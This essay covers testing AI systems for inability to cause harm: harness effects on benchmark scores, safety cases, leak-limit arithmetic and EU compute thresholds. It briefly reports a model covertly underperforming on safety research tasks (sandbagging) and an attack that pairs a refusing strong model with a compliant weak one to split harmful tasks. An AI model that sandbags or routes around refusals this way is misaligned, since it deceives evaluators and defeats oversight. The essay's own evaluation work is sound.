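For most deployed systems, no theorem covers the model, the harness and the tools together. Evaluators can still test such a system, but what they can conclude from a failure depends on how hard they tried to make it succeed.

| Claim | What supports it | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| No system with these channels can do the task | a proof that counts every channel | a channel that the proof left out, or a false assumption |
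| This system failed the task in this harness | test results | an error in the test; the result doesn't cover other harnesses |
| Skilled evaluators couldn't get the system to do the task | repeated attempts with better prompts, tools, memory and training | a method that nobody tried |

Apple's puzzle tests support only a claim about particular models in one harness without tools. Without a proof, an evaluator who claims that a system can't do something needs evidence that it kept failing despite serious attempts to improve its performance.

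Even a test with no successes leaves some room for doubt. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 25 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be 11%, and after 300 it could be 1%. At 1%, a user who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. To keep that user's chance below 5%, the evaluator would need to see about 17,500 failures in a row.

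A limit on what a system can ever do is also different from a limit on what it does reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured reliability with 544 prompts that people find easy. It reports that the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and on close variants of the question. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for employees. That is a good reason not to leave the work to them unsupervised, but it is weak evidence that they couldn't cause harm, because an attacker may need only one success.

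### How far the harness moves a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, runs models in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, among others:

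| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With no reasoning effort in the adapter, Astra beat its best score in the standard harness by 34 points. On the games it solved in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things twice. A newer version narrowed the gap only a little. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one.

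Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* says that Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and condensed context.

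François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks it is fair to test models with general settings that every customer can use, but not with harnesses custom-made for the benchmark. This rule is sensible for comparing models, but a safety limit needs a different one because an attacker can build a harness for a single purpose. In one advanced setup, Astra could run code and wrote its own solvers for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

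Studies of coding agents usually find much smaller effects on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The harness had more effect on token use, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a fortyfold difference in token use but a difference of at most 8 percentage points in success. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites larger differences on another coding benchmark, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

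One possible explanation is that most coding harnesses offer the same basic channels, such as a command line and access to files, so replacing one with another changes little, whereas ARC Prize's adapter opens a channel that the standard harness keeps closed. Another explanation, that stronger models need less help, fits only some of the results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published scores, reports a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depending on the harness, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Opus 4 and 4.5. But Astra is stronger still, and its score on the games changed by more than 30 points.

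*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a harness can change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. A system might solve half of the tasks with each of two harnesses, but nearly all of them with at least one of the two. An evaluator who wants to show that the system cannot solve a task therefore has to count the task as solved if the system solves it with any available harness.

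Small tests can exaggerate the effect of the harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on simulated customer service fell from 66.7% to 40.0% when only the harness changed. Each score came from 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks. Rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an unchanged setup changed its score by two tasks.

Tools also raise scores on tests of knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. An online summary, *Humanity’s Last Exam*, gives 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 64.7% with web search, code and up to three million tokens of condensed context. Because search results can contain the answers, the testers blocked web pages known to discuss the exam and checked transcripts for copied answers. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newer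 Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools. The gap between 56.8% and 74.2% reflects both the use of tools and a better model.

The harness can also contain a second model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, safety filters passed flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus answered in its place, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Refusals matter to a customer who needs answers, but they don't show that the model is unable to do the task. Approved customers can use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions under the name Mythos.

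### Arguing that a system is unable to cause harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear power and aviation have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that rests on an inability argument, which holds that an AI system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for hacking:

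1. Identify the easiest ways in which the system could cause unacceptable harm. For example, it might help someone without security expertise to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A system that can't help with the easiest attacks probably can't help with harder ones.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real ones, such as exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Measure how people at different skill levels perform, and use their results to set the threshold.
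3. Test the system both as an agent and as an assistant to people, where each fits the threat.
4. Show that the evaluators made a serious effort to bring out its abilities.

For the most capable attackers, that effort includes better prompts, a web browser, an agent harness and further training on relevant examples. Evaluators keep improving these until more work brings little gain, and they follow public leaderboards to learn which techniques help similar models.

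Goemans and colleagues count a model as unable to do a task only if it still can't do it with all safeguards removed. If the model could do the task but refuses, or if a filter stops it, the developer needs a different argument, called a control argument, supported by evidence of how well the safeguards resist attack.

The channels a test should include depend on who might use the system and how. If customers can connect their own software, the test should include the tools an attacker could attach, even if the developer supplies none. It should also include any memory that lasts between requests, which multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's game score by five. The test should allow as many tokens, attempts and parallel copies as an attacker could afford.

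Testers can easily overlook what a model can do in combination with another, because testing either model alone would miss it. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that someone can combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. The weaker model splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, and the strong model solves the difficult ones.

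The template lists several ways the argument could fail. Evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks that the system fails. A state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that makes better training data than anything the evaluators can get. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, so that a system that improves moderately after release doesn't reach that level.

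A system might also underperform deliberately (sandbagging). Goemans and colleagues thought models in 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this, but *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes evidence of it in a current model. Training the model on examples of success can reveal hidden abilities, but may fail if the examples are poor.

After release, an inability argument no longer holds if someone opens a channel that the test kept closed. OpenAI raised Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% using two settings, without changing the weights, so an argument that relied on the lower figure would not have covered a customer who used those settings. New tools, larger budgets, further training and stronger partner models can have the same effect. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor how people use the system, revise the safety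 case when circumstances change and have a procedure for taking the system offline quickly. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw them, so its safety case has to allow for future harnesses from the start.

The case for a stated limit has to be made again for each new model, because scores can rise sharply within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% even without the adapter.

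### Rules that draw the boundary at the model

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus other components such as a user interface. Many of the Act's rules apply to systems and depend on how they are used, for example in hiring. The duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could affect society on a large scale, fall on the provider of a general-purpose model.

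The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, draws a wider boundary for testing. It calls for state-of-the-art efforts to bring out a model's abilities, including by changing its harness, its tools and how much computation it uses when it runs. The test setup should match both the expected use and what people who misuse the model could realistically build. Providers therefore have to gather evidence from systems that contain the model, even though the duty applies to the model itself.

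The legal threshold is narrower. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing that level. The total includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data before release, but not computation during use.

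A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. A run of 130 billion tokens, as many as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote, takes 2.6 × 10²². The run uses 130 million times as much computation as the answer, but the model's total training computation is the same in both cases.

Building a harness for someone else's model also doesn't generally make a company a provider. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A harness uses no training computation, however much it improves the model's performance.

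In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using thresholds on training computation to choose which models need closer scrutiny, with further tests to decide what precautions those models need. Training computation correlates with a model's abilities. A developer can estimate it before training begins, an outsider can check it, and measuring it costs far less than a full evaluation.

That is a strong case for using a threshold to decide what to test first, but not for treating a model below it as safe, because the threshold can miss a smaller model with an effective harness. The Act partly allows for this. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its autonomy and the tools it can access, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

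In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but gave less priority to work on systemic-risk criteria. A higher threshold without better criteria would be easier to administer, but would leave more to officials' judgement when a harness makes a smaller model dangerous.

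The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, so anyone relying on 10²⁵ should check the current text. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and also counts only training compute, including later fine-tuning.

### A limit written out in full

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads a confidential archive of 10 gigabytes and writes reports for outside clients. The company wants to limit how much of the archive the agent could leak, and to know whether the agent could find security flaws in software. The first limit can come from counting, but the second has to come from tests. With invented numbers, the two statements might look like this:

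| | Leaking the archive | Finding security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and limit | At most 102 million bits about the archive reach clients | At 95% confidence, the system can solve fewer than 1% of tasks like those in the test |
| Boundary | The archive, model, harness, memory and code interpreter | One version of the model and harness, and a user without security training |
| Permitted channels | Exactly 100 plain-text reports a day, each up to 2,000 tokens, released at midnight | A code interpreter without internet access, web pages of up to 100,000 tokens (1.7 million bits) per attempt, and stored notes of up to a million tokens (17 million bits); no other AI models |
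| Duration | 30 days | Ten attempts per task, each up to five million tokens |
| Evidence | The count below, network logs, and failed attempts by testers to send data out another way | No successes on 300 randomly chosen tasks, after evaluators had removed the safeguards, trained the model on similar tasks and stopped finding better prompts or harnesses |
| Reassess when | Someone adds an output, raises a cap or gives another system access to the archive | Someone changes the model, harness, tools, memory or budget, a better technique becomes public, or six months pass |

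The leak limit follows from the number of possible reports. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, there are fewer than 2^34,001 different reports of up to 2,000 tokens, so each carries at most 34,001 bits. In 30 days the agent sends 3,000 reports:

3,000 × 34,001 ≈ 1.02 × 10⁸ bits

This is about 13 megabytes, or 0.13% of the archive. If the archive compresses to a tenth of its size, the share could be as high as 1.3%. Fixing the number of reports and their release time prevents the agent from sending information through when or how often it writes.

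The company can replace the model without recalculating this limit, because it holds for any model, including one that leaks as much data as it can. The limit protects the bulk of the archive, but 13 megabytes is enough to hold every password the company has, so short secrets need another safeguard.

The limit on security flaws needs a new test whenever the model changes, and it applies only to tasks like those in the test. Even 1% of those tasks may be too many, because an attacker who can choose among 10,000 similar programs might find nearly 100 that the system can break into.
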